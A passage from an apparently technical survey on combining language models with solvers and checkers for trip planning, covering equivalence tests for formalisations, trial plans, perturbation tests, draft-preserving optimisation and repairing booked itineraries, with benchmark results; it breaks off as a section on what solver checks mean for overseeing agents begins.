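and then for one that satisfies the second set but not the first. If it proves that neither exists, the two sets accept exactly the same plans. Otherwise it returns an example, such as A, B, C with a return at 14:25, and the agent can ask the traveller whether that plan would be acceptable.

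The two versions may use different variables, which have to be matched before the versions can be compared. EquivaMap, a method that *ModelEquivBench* (2026) describes, has a language model propose the match and then verifies that it preserves feasible and optimal solutions. *ORGEval* (2025) turns each version into a graph of variables and constraints and tests whether the graphs are the same apart from the names. *ModelEquivBench* reports several kinds of equivalence separately and leaves a question open when it can't prove the answer. Researchers mostly use such methods to compare a language model's work with a reference known to be right. A traveller has no such reference, so two versions that match perfectly might still contain the same mistake.

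Generating more versions with the same model helps only a little. Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B write eight formalisations of each problem in one benchmark. The most common answer was right for 39.3% of the problems, compared with 35.1% for a single attempt, although at least one of the eight was right for 50.6%. *FOL-Proof* (2026) gets its second version without a language model, by deriving the possible logical meanings of a sentence from a grammar of English. It then tests whether the model's translation is equivalent to one of these meanings. The two versions are less likely to share mistakes, but the method works only for sentences the grammar can analyse.

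### Trial plans

Luo and colleagues test a formalisation with plans they know to be good or bad. They fix the route, remove the objective, and have the solver check only whether the constraints allow it. If the constraints forbid a good plan, one of them is wrong or shouldn't be there, and if they allow a bad plan, something is missing or too loose. For the request to return by 14:00, A, B, D is a good trial plan and A, B, C is a bad one. The formalisation with 15:00 would allow A, B, C as well as A, B, D, which exposes the error.

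Each bad plan should break only one constraint. The plan A, C, B reaches B after its last entry, but it also returns too late, at 14:40. A formalisation that omitted B's last entry would still reject the plan for its late return, so the test would not reveal the omission. Luo and colleagues deal with this by changing the test data. With the return deadline set to 15:00, A, C, B breaks only the last-entry constraint at B.

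They applied the method to 7,347 programs whose best value was already correct. It rejected 550, or 7.5%, of which 450 had left out a constraint and 100 had a constraint that was too strict. Seventy-seven of the failures involved time windows. Using these tests in training also raised the trained model's final success rate to 93%, compared with 89% without them.

Omissions were rare in Amonkar and colleagues' sample but common in Luo and colleagues', probably because Luo and colleagues looked only at programs that gave the correct optimal value. That excluded many programs with a wrong constraint, which often changes the value, but kept those that left out a constraint if the best plan is the same without it.

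The drawback is that someone has to know which trial plans are good. Programmers can prepare plans once for rules that every trip shares, such as opening hours and the return time. An unusual request needs new plans, and a model that misread the request may mislabel them.

### Changing the data and solving again

A hard-coded answer stays the same when the data change. If a tester moves B's last entry time to 11:00, a program that searches would return A, C, D, while one that only prints A, B, C would still send the traveller to B at 11:05.

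The same idea can reveal missing constraints. Lian and colleagues make an extreme change to one number, such as cutting a capacity to a thousandth of its original size. If the best value changes by less than 5%, they treat the constraint as probably missing and have the model repair the program. Their full system, which also makes the model work through the problem in stages, raised the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1% with the strongest model.

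The 5% rule also rejects many correct formalisations. In the original example, closing D altogether leaves the best score at 27, so the rule would report D's opening hours as missing. Li and Hai tried the rule on 326 correct models of short optimisation problems, and it flagged 54.9% of them.

Li and Hai propose tests that a correct model can't fail. For example, a later return time can never lower the best score. If the traveller has to be back by 10:00, the best score must be zero, because even visiting D alone takes until 10:15. None of the 326 correct models failed the tests. Li and Hai then planted one error at a time in these models. The table shows how many of the faulty models the tests caught, with and without a trusted list of the constraints, and how many still had the right best score despite the error.

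| Planted error | Caught with a trusted list | Caught without one | Right best value anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 5% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0% | 42% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 12% |
| Limit written in as a fixed number | 60.8% | 37.5% | 34% |
| Coefficient written in as a fixed number | 38.8% | 38.8% | 36% |

These tests wouldn't catch a return time that the model had misread, but tracing would. A program that reads the time from its data responds correctly to every change, even if the data wrongly give 15:00.

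Language models used as judges caught more. Five votes by DeepSeek-V4-flash gave the best result, catching 93.2% of 132 faulty models but also rejecting 11.7% of 60 correct ones. Unlike a judge's vote, a failed test proves that the model doesn't fit the roles listed for its numbers and identifies the number involved. It seems sensible to run the tests first and treat the judge's objections as reasons to recheck the model.

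### When one model writes both the plan and the constraints

An agent might write both a plan and the constraints for checking it. The check is still useful because it can find where the plan doesn't match the model's own understanding of the request. If the model records B's last entry time correctly but then drafts A, C, B, the checker rejects the draft. The traveller can also read the constraints.

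The check can't find a misunderstanding that affects both sides of the comparison. Li and Hai's result for omissions is the clearest evidence. Without a trusted list of constraints, their tests have to take the constraints from the model under test, so an omitted constraint is missing from both sides, and the tests caught none of them. Lian and colleagues similarly object to having a model review its own code, because the reviewer shares the gaps that caused the error.

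As a rough calculation, suppose a model misreads 8% of requests. If the same misreading shapes both the plan and the constraints, the check catches none of these errors. If a second writer produces the constraints and also misreads 8% of requests, independently of the first, both misread only 0.64% of requests, and not always in the same way. But if half of the misreadings come from wording that would mislead either writer, errors in about 4% of requests would go undetected.

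A model that has already drafted the plan A, B, C, with a return at 14:25, may write constraints that this plan already meets. Whoever writes the constraints should therefore work only from the request and finish before seeing a plan.

An independent checker is also useful when a solver produces the plan. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined wrong answers from programs that three models wrote for an established solver. For each model, at least 83.8% of the wrong answers broke a constraint of the real problem, and only a small share were feasible but not optimal. A checker with the right constraints would reject most of these wrong answers, but it couldn't supply a better plan.

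When programmers have already written the constraints that every trip shares, a second model only needs to write the constraints specific to the trip, using the traveller's words. If its version has 14:00 where the first model's has 15:00, the agent can ask the traveller which is right before running the solver.

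## Keeping the model's draft and optimising around it

Travellers have many wishes that no one has written down as constraints or scores, and a solver can't act on those. A model that drafts a weekend of quiet museums may leave out the most famous one, save a viewpoint for sunset and put a café after a long visit, although no rule required any of this. An optimiser can keep most of these choices by looking for a feasible plan close to the draft, but it loses them if it receives only a list of sights. *LLMs for Human Mobility* describes pipelines in which planning or optimisation tools adjust the model's itinerary until it is feasible.

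In the four-sight example, the optimiser would keep the three sights in the model's draft (A, C, B) and look for an order that works. Of the six possible orders, only A, B, C gets the visitor into every sight. That is also the best plan, with 27 points. The optimiser wouldn't need the scores to find it, because the model had already picked the right three sights.

### Google's trip planner, step by step

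Zhai and Awasthi describe the system Google built for AI trip ideas in Search, a feature that suggests day-by-day itineraries. A Gemini model first drafts the trip as a list of activities, each with a suggested duration and a level of importance to the request. The system looks up current opening hours and travel times, and searches for relevant activities that could serve as substitutes. An optimisation algorithm then processes the draft and these results in two stages.

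In the first stage, which deals with single days, the algorithm finds the best timetable for every set of activities up to a certain size and gives each set a score. The score depends mainly on how similar the day is to the draft and whether the timetable is feasible. A completely infeasible day scores zero. With 12 activities and at most five in a day, there would be 1,585 sets to score, few enough for an exhaustive search.

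Zhai and Awasthi use dynamic programming for this search. They don't print a formula, but a standard one stores the earliest time $f(S, j)$ at which the visitor can finish all the sights in a set $S$, ending with sight $j$:

$$f(S, j) = \min_{i \in S \setminus \{j\}} \max\left(o_j,\; f(S \setminus \{j\},\, i) + t_{ij}\right) + v_j.$$

The program discards any option in which the visit to $j$ would start after $c_j$. For the set of A, B and C in the example, this leaves only the order A, B, C.

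In the second stage, the algorithm picks a set of activities for each day to maximise the total score without repeating an activity. This is a version of weighted set packing, which is NP-hard, and it resembles the master problem in branch-and-price. Google's algorithm uses local search rather than an exact method. It starts from the draft and exchanges activities between two days at a time for as long as the total score rises.

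In one illustration, the draft includes a visit to a science museum after it closes. The algorithm moves the visit to an earlier slot on the first day. This leaves time to move a morning hike from the third day to the second, when the other activities are closer to the hike.

Exchanges between two days can miss an improvement that requires changing three days at once. Zhai and Awasthi found local search effective because it starts from the draft and the objective favours plans close to the draft. The resulting plan stays close to the draft, so it is good only if the draft was good.

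Two examples show what the model's draft and the optimiser each contribute. One user wanted a weekend in New York with lesser-known museums and no large crowds. The full system suggested places such as the Museum of the Moving Image and the New York Transit Museum. Without the model's draft, the itinerary also included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim. Another user wanted art museums and panoramic views in San Francisco. The model picked suitable places, including the de Young museum and Coit Tower, but one day required a long trip across the city. The optimiser regrouped the activities while keeping the intent of the draft.

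Zhai and Awasthi don't define similarity. They also report no success rates, so these examples don't show how often the system improves or damages a draft. According to Google's *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search*, the company has since added travel planning to Canvas, a workspace in its AI Mode. Its current planner may therefore work differently.

### Who acts last

In Google's system, the optimiser produces the final itinerary. In other systems, the model acts after the optimiser, and any change it makes at that stage can make a feasible plan infeasible.

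*ITINERA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that plans one-day city walks and has the model choose the sights last. A program retrieves places that match the request, groups nearby ones and arranges them along a short route. GPT-4 then picks some of them and writes the itinerary. It is instructed to keep the given order, but the paper describes no step that checks whether it did. The paper also leaves visit lengths and travel times between places to future work, so the system can't determine whether a visitor would reach a museum before it closes.

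A short route can be unworkable. In the four-sight example, the shortest round trip from the hotel visits the sights in the order A, B, C, D or the reverse. A model that picked the three best sights and kept their order would get A, B, C from the first route and C, B, A from the second. On the second, the visitor would reach A about four hours after the last admission time.

Tang and colleagues also tested their system without the optimiser, letting the model order the places itself. On trips in Shanghai, the extra distance per stop, compared with the shortest route, rose from 86 to 243 metres. But the plans included slightly more of the places in the reference itineraries (32.8% instead of 31.4%), and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated them a slightly better match for the requests. The differences are small, but they suggest that arranging places for a short route can make a plan fit the request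 less well. Still, 464 users gave the full system an average of 3.5 for how well it matched their requests, compared with 2.6 for GPT-4 alone.

In *ROAM*, by Ye and Lin, the optimiser chooses the sights, their order and the times before the model writes the itinerary. The program that checks the model's output doesn't test the opening hours again. Suppose the optimiser gives the model sights A, B and C, in that order, with a start at 09:20, and the model rounds the start to 09:30. The visitor would then reach C at 12:35, five minutes after the last entry, but the itinerary would still pass the check.

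Larger edits carry the same risk. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, a model revises *TravelPlanner* plans to fit the budget. This raised the share of plans that met every constraint from 25% to 35%, but lowered the share of common-sense checks passed from 88.9% to 81.1%. When the model revised plans to fit all the constraints instead of only the budget, the share of common-sense checks passed rose to 91.9%. *TriFlow* (2025) improves a plan's quality only after the plan meets every constraint, and then allows only changes that keep it feasible.

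In *Embark Now* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model reads the request and sets parameters such as the required sights, the hours per day and the pace, but it doesn't write the itinerary. A planning program builds the trip, starting with a group of nearby sights for each day. If a required sight doesn't fit on its assigned day, it can replace a less important sight of the same type on another day.

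This planner runs last, but it has no draft to preserve. It scores each sight by its rating, its number of ratings and its similarity to the sights the traveller named. There might be other reasons for a model to include a sight, but they would not affect the score.

| System | Who chooses the sights | Who sets the order | Who acts last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's planner | Model, with substitutions by the optimiser | Optimiser | Optimiser |
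| *ITINERA* | Model, from a list of candidates | Optimiser, by distance | Model |
| *ROAM* | Retrieval program and optimiser | Optimiser | Model |
| *Embark Now* | Planner, using parameters from the model | Planner | Planner |

The simplest safeguard is to run the checker on the itinerary that the traveller will receive. A system can also have the model write only the descriptions and let a program insert the times.

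### Whether more sights make a better trip

Ye and Lin tested *ROAM* with 36 queries for three-day trips in four Chinese cities. With a sunny forecast, its plans averaged 27.5 sights, compared with 19.3 when the same model worked alone. With rain forecast, the figures were 26.25 and 17.75. In sunny weather, its routes were longer per stop than the model's own, at 677 metres compared with 633. The reported threefold improvement is over a version that could search the database but had no optimiser.

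As the first section mentioned, roughly 30% of the visits fell outside opening hours when Ye and Lin removed the repair step. That figure comes from a qualitative summary and describes only arrivals after closing, the one error with opening hours that their feasibility condition covers. For a building that is open from $o$ to $c$, with arrival at $a$ and a visit of length $\tau$, a condition that also covers early arrivals and the end of the visit is

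$$\max(a, o) + \tau \le c.$$

Under this stricter condition, more than 30% of visits may have been unworkable without the repair step, and some may still be unworkable after it.

The repair step can also lose sights unnecessarily. As described, it swaps a sight that breaks the condition with each later one in turn and keeps a swap if the number of violations falls. After at most ten rounds, it drops any sights that still break the condition. In the draft A, C, B, the sight that breaks the condition is B, and no sight comes after it to swap with, so the step drops B and leaves A, C, with a score of 19. An exhaustive search would have found A, B, C. Ye and Lin acknowledge that the written itinerary doesn't always mention dropped sights, so the traveller may not find out.

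The higher number of sights is weak evidence of a better trip. For sightseeing requests, *ROAM* scheduled 34.5 sights in three days, or 11.5 a day. Visits averaging an hour, the system's default, would leave half an hour of a 12-hour day for all travel and meals. Either many visits were shorter, or the days weren't workable. Ye and Lin also ran each query only once and had no travellers rate the plans.

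*Embark Now* has a similar weakness. On 5,040 simulated requests in Beijing and Tianjin, its plans had the highest average total score, but the planner uses that score to choose between plans. It can also shorten visits to fit in more sights. In Beijing it averaged 210 points, compared with 107 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of that gap arose because places in DeepSeek-R1's plans that didn't match the database, some of them invented, scored zero. When Qi and colleagues gave those places an average score, DeepSeek-R1's total rose to 201, which left *Embark Now* 4.5% ahead. Inventing places is a serious fault, but a checker could catch it without a new planner.

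### How to measure closeness

An optimiser needs a definition of "close", and the definition affects which plan it finds. One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of stops that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one list into another. The table applies this measure to three feasible repairs of the draft A, C, B.

| Repair | Draft sights kept | Edit distance | Edit distance if a move counts as one edit | Score |
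|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| A, C, D | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| A, C | 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 19 |

By ordinary edit distance, the best plan (A, B, C) is the furthest of the three repairs from the draft, even though it keeps every sight. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners* (2025) counts moving a step as one change, the same as adding or removing one. That is a fairer measure of the best plan, but it puts all three repairs at the same distance from the draft.

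*Grab a Coffee* (2026) describes an exact method for repairing sequences, using a dynamic program that changes the fewest positions needed to meet the rules. Some positions can be locked. If no valid repair exists among the allowed candidates, the program reports failure instead of returning a broken sequence. This guarantee is useful, but counting positions suits trips badly. If the draft is A, C, B, replacing any one stop with D changes one position, while swapping the last two stops to get A, B, C changes two. The method uses scores only to choose among repairs that tie for the fewest changes, so if any of the plans with D is valid, it would never consider A, B, C.

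For most trips, it makes more sense to count the sights that survive, weighted by their importance. Let $K$ be the set of sights in the draft and $w_i$ the importance that the model gave to sight $i$. With scores $p_i$ and yes-or-no variables $y_i$ as before, the optimiser can maximise

$$\sum_i p_i\, y_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in K} w_i\, y_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much closeness matters. This is still an orienteering problem, with a bonus for the sights in the draft, so the earlier algorithms work without changes. Substitutes have no bonus and usually enter only when a draft sight doesn't fit.

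This measure ignores order and timing, which is fine if the model's order is arbitrary but not if the draft schedules a visit to a viewpoint for sunset. The model could mark the activities whose time matters, and the optimiser could subtract points for each minute it moves them while rearranging everything else freely.

### When the draft is poor

If the model drafts only A and D, an optimiser that only minimised changes would return that plan because it is feasible, although its score of 15 is 44% below the best. The objective above allows additions, but the result still depends on $\lambda$. If every draft sight has an importance of 1, the plan A, B, C is worth $27 + \lambda$ and the plan A, C, D is worth $24 + 2\lambda$, so the optimiser keeps D whenever $\lambda$ is above 3.

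Whether that is a mistake depends on why D was in the draft. Losing three points may be worthwhile if the traveller said their grandfather worked there, but not if the model just picked a famous name. The importance ratings are meant to distinguish these cases, so they are useless if the model rates everything as important.

A poor draft can also mislead the search. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that repairs a starting plan by local search. For comparison, they also ran LPG from an empty plan. They used the Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld puzzles described earlier and a logistics task in which trucks and planes deliver packages.

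| | Search steps, empty start | Search steps, GPT-4's draft | Final plan length, empty start | Final plan length, GPT-4's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15.8 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Logistics | 77.5 | 51.3 | 23.7 | 32.2 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 15.8 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

Every final plan was valid, because LPG is sound, and about half of each draft remained in the final plan. Starting from the drafts greatly reduced search in Blocksworld and logistics, but did not reduce it in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved only 4.3% of the problems by itself. It also led to longer final plans in all three tasks, by 27% in Blocksworld and 36% in logistics, evidently because the repairs left unnecessary steps in place.

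A newer model had a similar problem on a different task. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, used model answers as starting points for a local search that fits a network of variables onto a quantum chip. With GPT-5.2's answers, the final solutions were on average 18.8% from the best known, slightly worse than the 16.7% from random starts. With the best of eight answers from a small model trained for the task, the gap fell to 10.0%. GPT-5.2's result reflects blank starts as well as bad drafts, because the search started blank whenever the model called a solvable problem impossible or gave an unreadable answer.

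In these tests the draft was only a starting point, so a longer or better search could have moved away from it. If an optimiser rewards closeness to the draft, even an exact solver will stay near a bad one when the bonus is large enough, because a plan close to the draft then has the highest value.

One safeguard is to solve the trip again without the bonus. If the new plan scores far higher, or if the closest feasible plan keeps little of the draft, the system can ask the model for another draft or show the traveller both plans.

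This comparison won't reveal a misread request if the same model produced both the draft and the scores. If the model overlooked "nothing too crowded", substitutes can help only if the system searches for them using the traveller's own words rather than the draft.

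## Revising an accepted itinerary when something falls through

A planner can freely change a draft that nobody has acted on. Once a traveller has accepted a plan, they may have bought timed tickets, paid for a hotel and arranged to meet a friend. If a museum then closes, a new plan can meet every constraint in the original request and still be bad because it discards arrangements that would still have worked.

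Suppose the traveller has booked the best plan in the four-sight example, with A at 09:20, B at 11:05 and C at 12:25, and then C closes for the day. Two plans now tie for the best score, 23. The plan A, B, D keeps the first two visits at their booked times and adds D at 12:35. The plan A, D, B puts D at 11:15 and moves B to 12:30, which makes the ticket for B useless. A solver that maximises only the score may return either plan, and a checker that tests only the entry windows passes both.

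### Counting the changes

Plan stability is how much of an accepted plan survives a revision. The idea comes from Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, who compared planning again from scratch with adapting the old plan. Adapting preserved more of the old plan and could also be faster. Their measure counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If $P$ is the accepted plan and $P'$ the revision, the distance is

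$$d(P, P') = |P \setminus P'| + |P' \setminus P|.$$

The answer depends on whether "visit B" and "visit B at 11:05" count as the same action.

| Revised plan | Score | Changes, ignoring times | Changes, counting times | Bookings lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 18 | 1 | 1 | C |
| A, B, D | 23 | 2 | 2 | C |
| A, D, B | 23 | 2 | 4 | C and B |

The measure can separate the two plans that score 23 only if it includes times. With or without times, it ranks plan A, B first, because adding D to the empty afternoon counts as a change. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) also considers counting only what the old plan loses. If that count includes times, plan A, B ties with plan A, B, D at one loss, and the score can decide between them.

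For whole trips, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, divide the itinerary into slots, such as the flight on a route, the hotel in a city or the set of attractions on a day. They report the number of edits and the share of the original slots that stay the same. If $F$ is the set of plans that are feasible after the disruption, the ideal revision is

$$P^* \in \arg\min_{X \in F}\; d(P, X).$$

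Feasibility comes first, so keeping more bookings never makes up for a plan that doesn't work.

### Some changes cost more than others

Even a careful count treats every change as equally bad. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) gives an example where this does harm. A driver is due to take a package to another city by van, and a second driver needs the van there because only a van can reach the next village. The first driver drops out, and the van is parked some way off. A replacement driver could use a truck, which gives a distance of 10 from the original plan by Fox and colleagues' measure, or fetch the van first, which gives 14. The truck scores better on this measure, but using it leaves the second driver without a van, and that driver loses 368 units of time.

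Babli and colleagues therefore measure whether the new plan reuses what the old one used, such as a particular van, and give half credit for a substitute of the same type. By this measure, fetching the van is closer to the original plan. A friend who has agreed to meet the traveller at B is in the same position as the second driver.

Talamadupula and colleagues treat each commitment as a goal that the planner may break at a price. In the notation used earlier, the solver would maximise

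$$\sum_i p_i\, y_i - \sum_{k \in K} q_k\, z_k,$$

where $K$ is the set of bookings and agreements, $z_k$ is 1 if the new plan breaks commitment $k$, and $q_k$ is the penalty for doing so. Any positive penalty for moving B makes A, B, D better than A, D, B.

Suppose D also stops admitting visitors at 12:00 that day. A, B, D no longer works, so the choice is between A, B (18 points) and A, D, B (23 points minus the penalty for moving B). Moving B is worthwhile if the penalty is below 5. The penalty may be that low for a ticket the traveller can change for free, but perhaps not for lunch with a friend.

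Talamadupula and colleagues used the same planner to compare three kinds of replanning: starting from scratch, staying similar to the old plan, and keeping commitments. They found that none of these aims is a good substitute for another, so a plan with few changes may not keep most commitments.

### Three ways to revise a trip

Yuan and colleagues compared three methods for revising disrupted trips from *TREK*. Each method received the original request, the accepted itinerary, a list of what had fallen through and the updated travel data. It had to return a complete revised itinerary or report that the request had become impossible.

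The first method plans the trip again with Z3. A language model reads the request once and extracts the requirements, and a fixed program turns them into a Z3 problem. The model writes no solver code, unlike the model in Hao and colleagues' system. The program tries up to 25 combinations of flights, hotels and other resources. It plans without the accepted itinerary, which Yuan and colleagues use only afterwards to count the changes.

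The second method, hierarchical repair, uses no language model. A hierarchical planner breaks a broad task into smaller ones until it reaches single actions. For the example, it might divide the day into a morning, a midday and an afternoon visit, and divide the afternoon visit into travelling to C and entering it. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, describe how the program that Yuan and colleagues used, IPyHOPPER, repairs such a plan:

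1. It finds the action that no longer works and returns to the task directly above it.
2. It looks for another way to carry out that task from the current situation.
3. It simulates the rest of the plan. If a later action now fails, it starts a new repair there.
4. If the task has no workable alternative, it moves up a level and tries to redo the larger task.
5. If it reaches the top without success, it reports failure.

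When C closes, the program replans only the afternoon visit. It chooses D, simulates the trip back to the hotel, which ends at 13:35, and stops. It doesn't need to move A or B. If D closed to new visitors at 12:00, there would be no alternative for the afternoon, so the program would replan the whole day and could find the order A, D, B.

In the third method, a language model edits the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items. This method comes from *iTIMO* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which set a different task. *iTIMO* used a model to spoil real itineraries with one change each, then tested whether other models could undo the change when given a hint about what was wrong, such as the distances or the variety of sights.

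OpenAI's o4-mini restored the exact original itinerary in 20% of the Melbourne cases that required adding a sight. But in 62%, its edit changed only the property named in the hint, so many of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable. The itineraries contain no visit times, so the test can't measure whether an edited plan is feasible. Yuan and colleagues extended the method to flights and hotels and allowed extra rounds of correction, one more than the number of disruptions.

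### When one thing falls through

The first test had 500 cases with one disruption each. In 375, a flight became unavailable, or a hotel or attraction that the traveller hadn't specifically required, and a valid revision existed. In the other 125, the traveller had required a particular hotel that became unavailable, so the correct answer was that no valid revision existed. The last two columns cover successful revisions only.

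| Method | Overall success | Possible trips repaired | Impossible trips recognised | Edits | Slots kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Z3, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 88.5% | 98.4% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Z3, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 90.1% | 68.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek | 88.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 1.0 | 92% |
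| Local editing, Gemini | 87.8% | 83.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing, Qwen | 67.0% | 73.3% | 48.0% | 1.0 | 92% |

The best Z3 version succeeded on 485 cases and hierarchical repair on 484, but Z3 changed more than six times as much of the trip. On the 346 trips that both repaired, Z3 made 6.8 edits on average and hierarchical repair made 1.0, so the difference isn't due to Z3 succeeding on harder cases.

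This isn't a weakness of solvers in general either. Z3 could return any feasible trip because the program didn't include a preference for keeping any of the original one. A penalty for each broken booking would add that preference, but the comparison didn't include a solver with that objective.

The edit count also leaves out changes to the order or times of visits, because a slot records only the set of attractions for a day. In the example, A, B, D and A, D, B would each count as one edit, although the second breaks the booking for B. Some of the one-edit repairs may therefore have moved visits that the traveller had booked for a fixed time.

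### When several things fall through at once

The second test had 200 cases, all with a valid revision. The table gives the number of successes out of 50 for each combination.

| Method | Overall | Flight, hotel | Flight, attraction | Hotel, attraction | All three | Edits | Slots kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, Gemini | 93.0% | 47 | 44 | 49 | 46 | 9.1 | 57% |
| Z3, DeepSeek | 85.5% | 41 | 42 | 48 | 40 | 9.1 | 57% |
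| Z3, Qwen | 84.0% | 41 | 41 | 46 | 40 | 9.0 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 89.0% | 47 | 41 | 49 | 41 | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing, DeepSeek | 75.5% | 37 | 46 | 36 | 32 | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing, Gemini | 67.0% | 46 | 36 | 33 | 19 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Local editing, Qwen | 67.0% | 31 | 37 | 42 | 24 | 2.2 | 86% |

Hierarchical repair and local editing averaged exactly one edit per disruption, the minimum possible, since each lost item must be removed. Neither method, then, succeeded on any trip by changing a second slot to make room for a replacement. Hierarchical repair had little chance of solving trips that needed this because it searched only for replacements for the lost items, while Z3 could change anything in the itinerary.

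The two methods mostly failed on different trips. Z3 with Gemini repaired 186 of the 200 trips and hierarchical repair 178, with 167 in common, so both failed on only three. Among the 375 possible trips with a single disruption, both failed on only two. Trying hierarchical repair first, then replanning with Z3 and Gemini if it failed, would therefore have solved nearly every case and kept most of the itinerary in most of them.

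The methods also differ in cost. The ranges cover the three language models.

| | Z3 | Hierarchical repair | Local editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, one disruption | 938–1,369 | 0 | 19,486–24,205 |
| Tokens, several | 1,086–1,594 | 0 | 34,843–67,631 |
| Median time, one disruption | 2–4 s | 2 s | 8–17 s |
| Median time, several | 3–4 s | 2 s | 12–31 s |
| 95th percentile, several | 8–12 s | 300 s | 24–52 s |

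Hierarchical repair was usually the fastest method, but when there were several disruptions, it hit its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases. Those 12 cases account for about 18 seconds of its 20-second average. The other 188 averaged about 2.4 seconds, so a much shorter limit would probably have prevented few repairs.

Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking of the three approaches. Besides revising differently, the methods received different feedback, could consider different replacements and had different numbers of attempts. The groups of compound cases use different itineraries, so the third disruption may not have caused local editing's poor results in cases with three. Yuan and colleagues also reran 326 local-editing cases after provider or execution errors, and the raw records for local editing with Qwen are missing.

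All the disruptions were artificial, and none happened partway through a trip. Zaidins and colleagues show that this timing matters. Suppose a traveller walks to the station for a train to the airport, and the train doesn't run. IPyHOPPER can restart the task "get to the airport" from the station, using a taxi. REWRITE, another repair algorithm, accepts only plans that its methods could have produced from the beginning, so it finds no solution unless one of those methods starts with a walk to the station and ends with a taxi.

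### When the model has to notice what else must change

*TripTide* (Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 disruptions that are less clear-cut than a missing hotel or flight, including tired travellers, unsafe neighbourhoods and bad weather. Half of the travellers welcome changes, and the other half want as few as possible. If one activity fails for someone in the second group, the model is allowed to change only that activity.

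GPT-4o dealt with the disruption in 90% of three-day trips but only 80% of seven-day trips. Between 29% and 42% of its revised plans met every constraint, depending on trip length. Three experts who reviewed 100 revisions found that some were superficial, and that models didn't always adjust later activities after changing an earlier one. In one case, the traveller couldn't visit an underground garden at 18:00 because of darkness, and the model replaced it with a zoo visit at 19:30, when it would still be dark.

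The benchmark's stability scores can be misleading. One of them compares the sights' average distance from public transport before and after the revision. A trip with entirely different sights could get a perfect score if the averages matched, and a model that ignored the disruption would get one too. It is safer to measure stability only on revisions that work, as Yuan and colleagues do.

Sometimes nothing falls through, but the traveller adds a condition. *Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the same requests with the conditions in different orders, and reported how often the final plan kept to the budget.

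| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions at once | 52% | 44% |
| Budget added last | 63% | 67% |
| Budget first, then a condition on rooms or food | 47% | 45% |

Every row has the same set of conditions, so a complete solver would find a plan in all three cases or in none. The models apparently gave the latest message too much weight. In another test, the traveller asked for extras "if possible", such as more meals at highly rated restaurants, but the budget couldn't cover them. GPT-4o went over budget to provide them in 59% of cases and Llama in 62%. These models are old, but the test is worth repeating on any agent that revises trips through conversation.

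### Choosing a method

An agent should first run the checker on the accepted plan with the new data, since a delayed flight may not affect anything else. If the plan fails and the trip has bookings, the agent should first try to repair it. The repair should have a short time limit, and the checker should test the repaired plan against the bookings as well as the original request.

Replanning makes sense when repair fails, when the traveller hasn't booked anything yet, or when keeping every booking would make the trip much worse. If there are bookings, the solver should include a penalty for breaking each one. As with a model's draft, solving again without the penalties shows how many points the trip loses by keeping the bookings, and the traveller can decide whether to give one up.

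Local editing by a model is most useful when the replacement is a matter of taste, such as "somewhere quiet instead of C", or when nobody has written the task hierarchy that repair needs. The edits still need a checker, because even in the single-disruption test the best version failed on about 15% of the trips that had a valid revision.

An agent should report that no revision works only if a complete solver has proved this for the updated trip. A failed repair or an unsuccessful search through 25 combinations is not enough. The perfect refusal rates in Yuan and colleagues' test don't show that a method can prove in general that no revision works, because every impossible case had the same cause, which an agent could find by comparing the required hotel with the list of disruptions.

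A solver's proof that no plan exists can come from a mistranslated request, so the agent should first check the unsatisfiable core (a set of constraints that can't all be met), as Sarkar's system does. The agent can also make the opposite mistake and drop a requirement without telling anyone. With DeepSeek, the Z3 method failed to recognise 40 of the 125 impossible trips, perhaps because the model hadn't recorded that the hotel was required. If the traveller in the example came to the city mainly to see C, replacing it with D doesn't repair the plan, and the agent should ask whether they still want to go.

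## What solver checks can and cannot do for overseeing agents

The same kinds of check can be applied to agents that make bookings and payments or change files. Mistakes there can do more harm than spoiling a day's sightseeing and may be impossible to undo, so whoever oversees the agent needs to know exactly what a pass means. It means that a specific plan meets a specific set of constraints in the checker's model of the world, which consists of the records it reads and its assumptions about what each action does.

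Write $P$ for the statement that the agent carries out the plan, $W$ for the model and $C$ for the constraints. When a sound checker passes the plan, it has established that

$$W \wedge P \Rightarrow C.$$

To conclude that nobody will come to harm, an overseer has to assume four more things. Each can fail in the four-sight example.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
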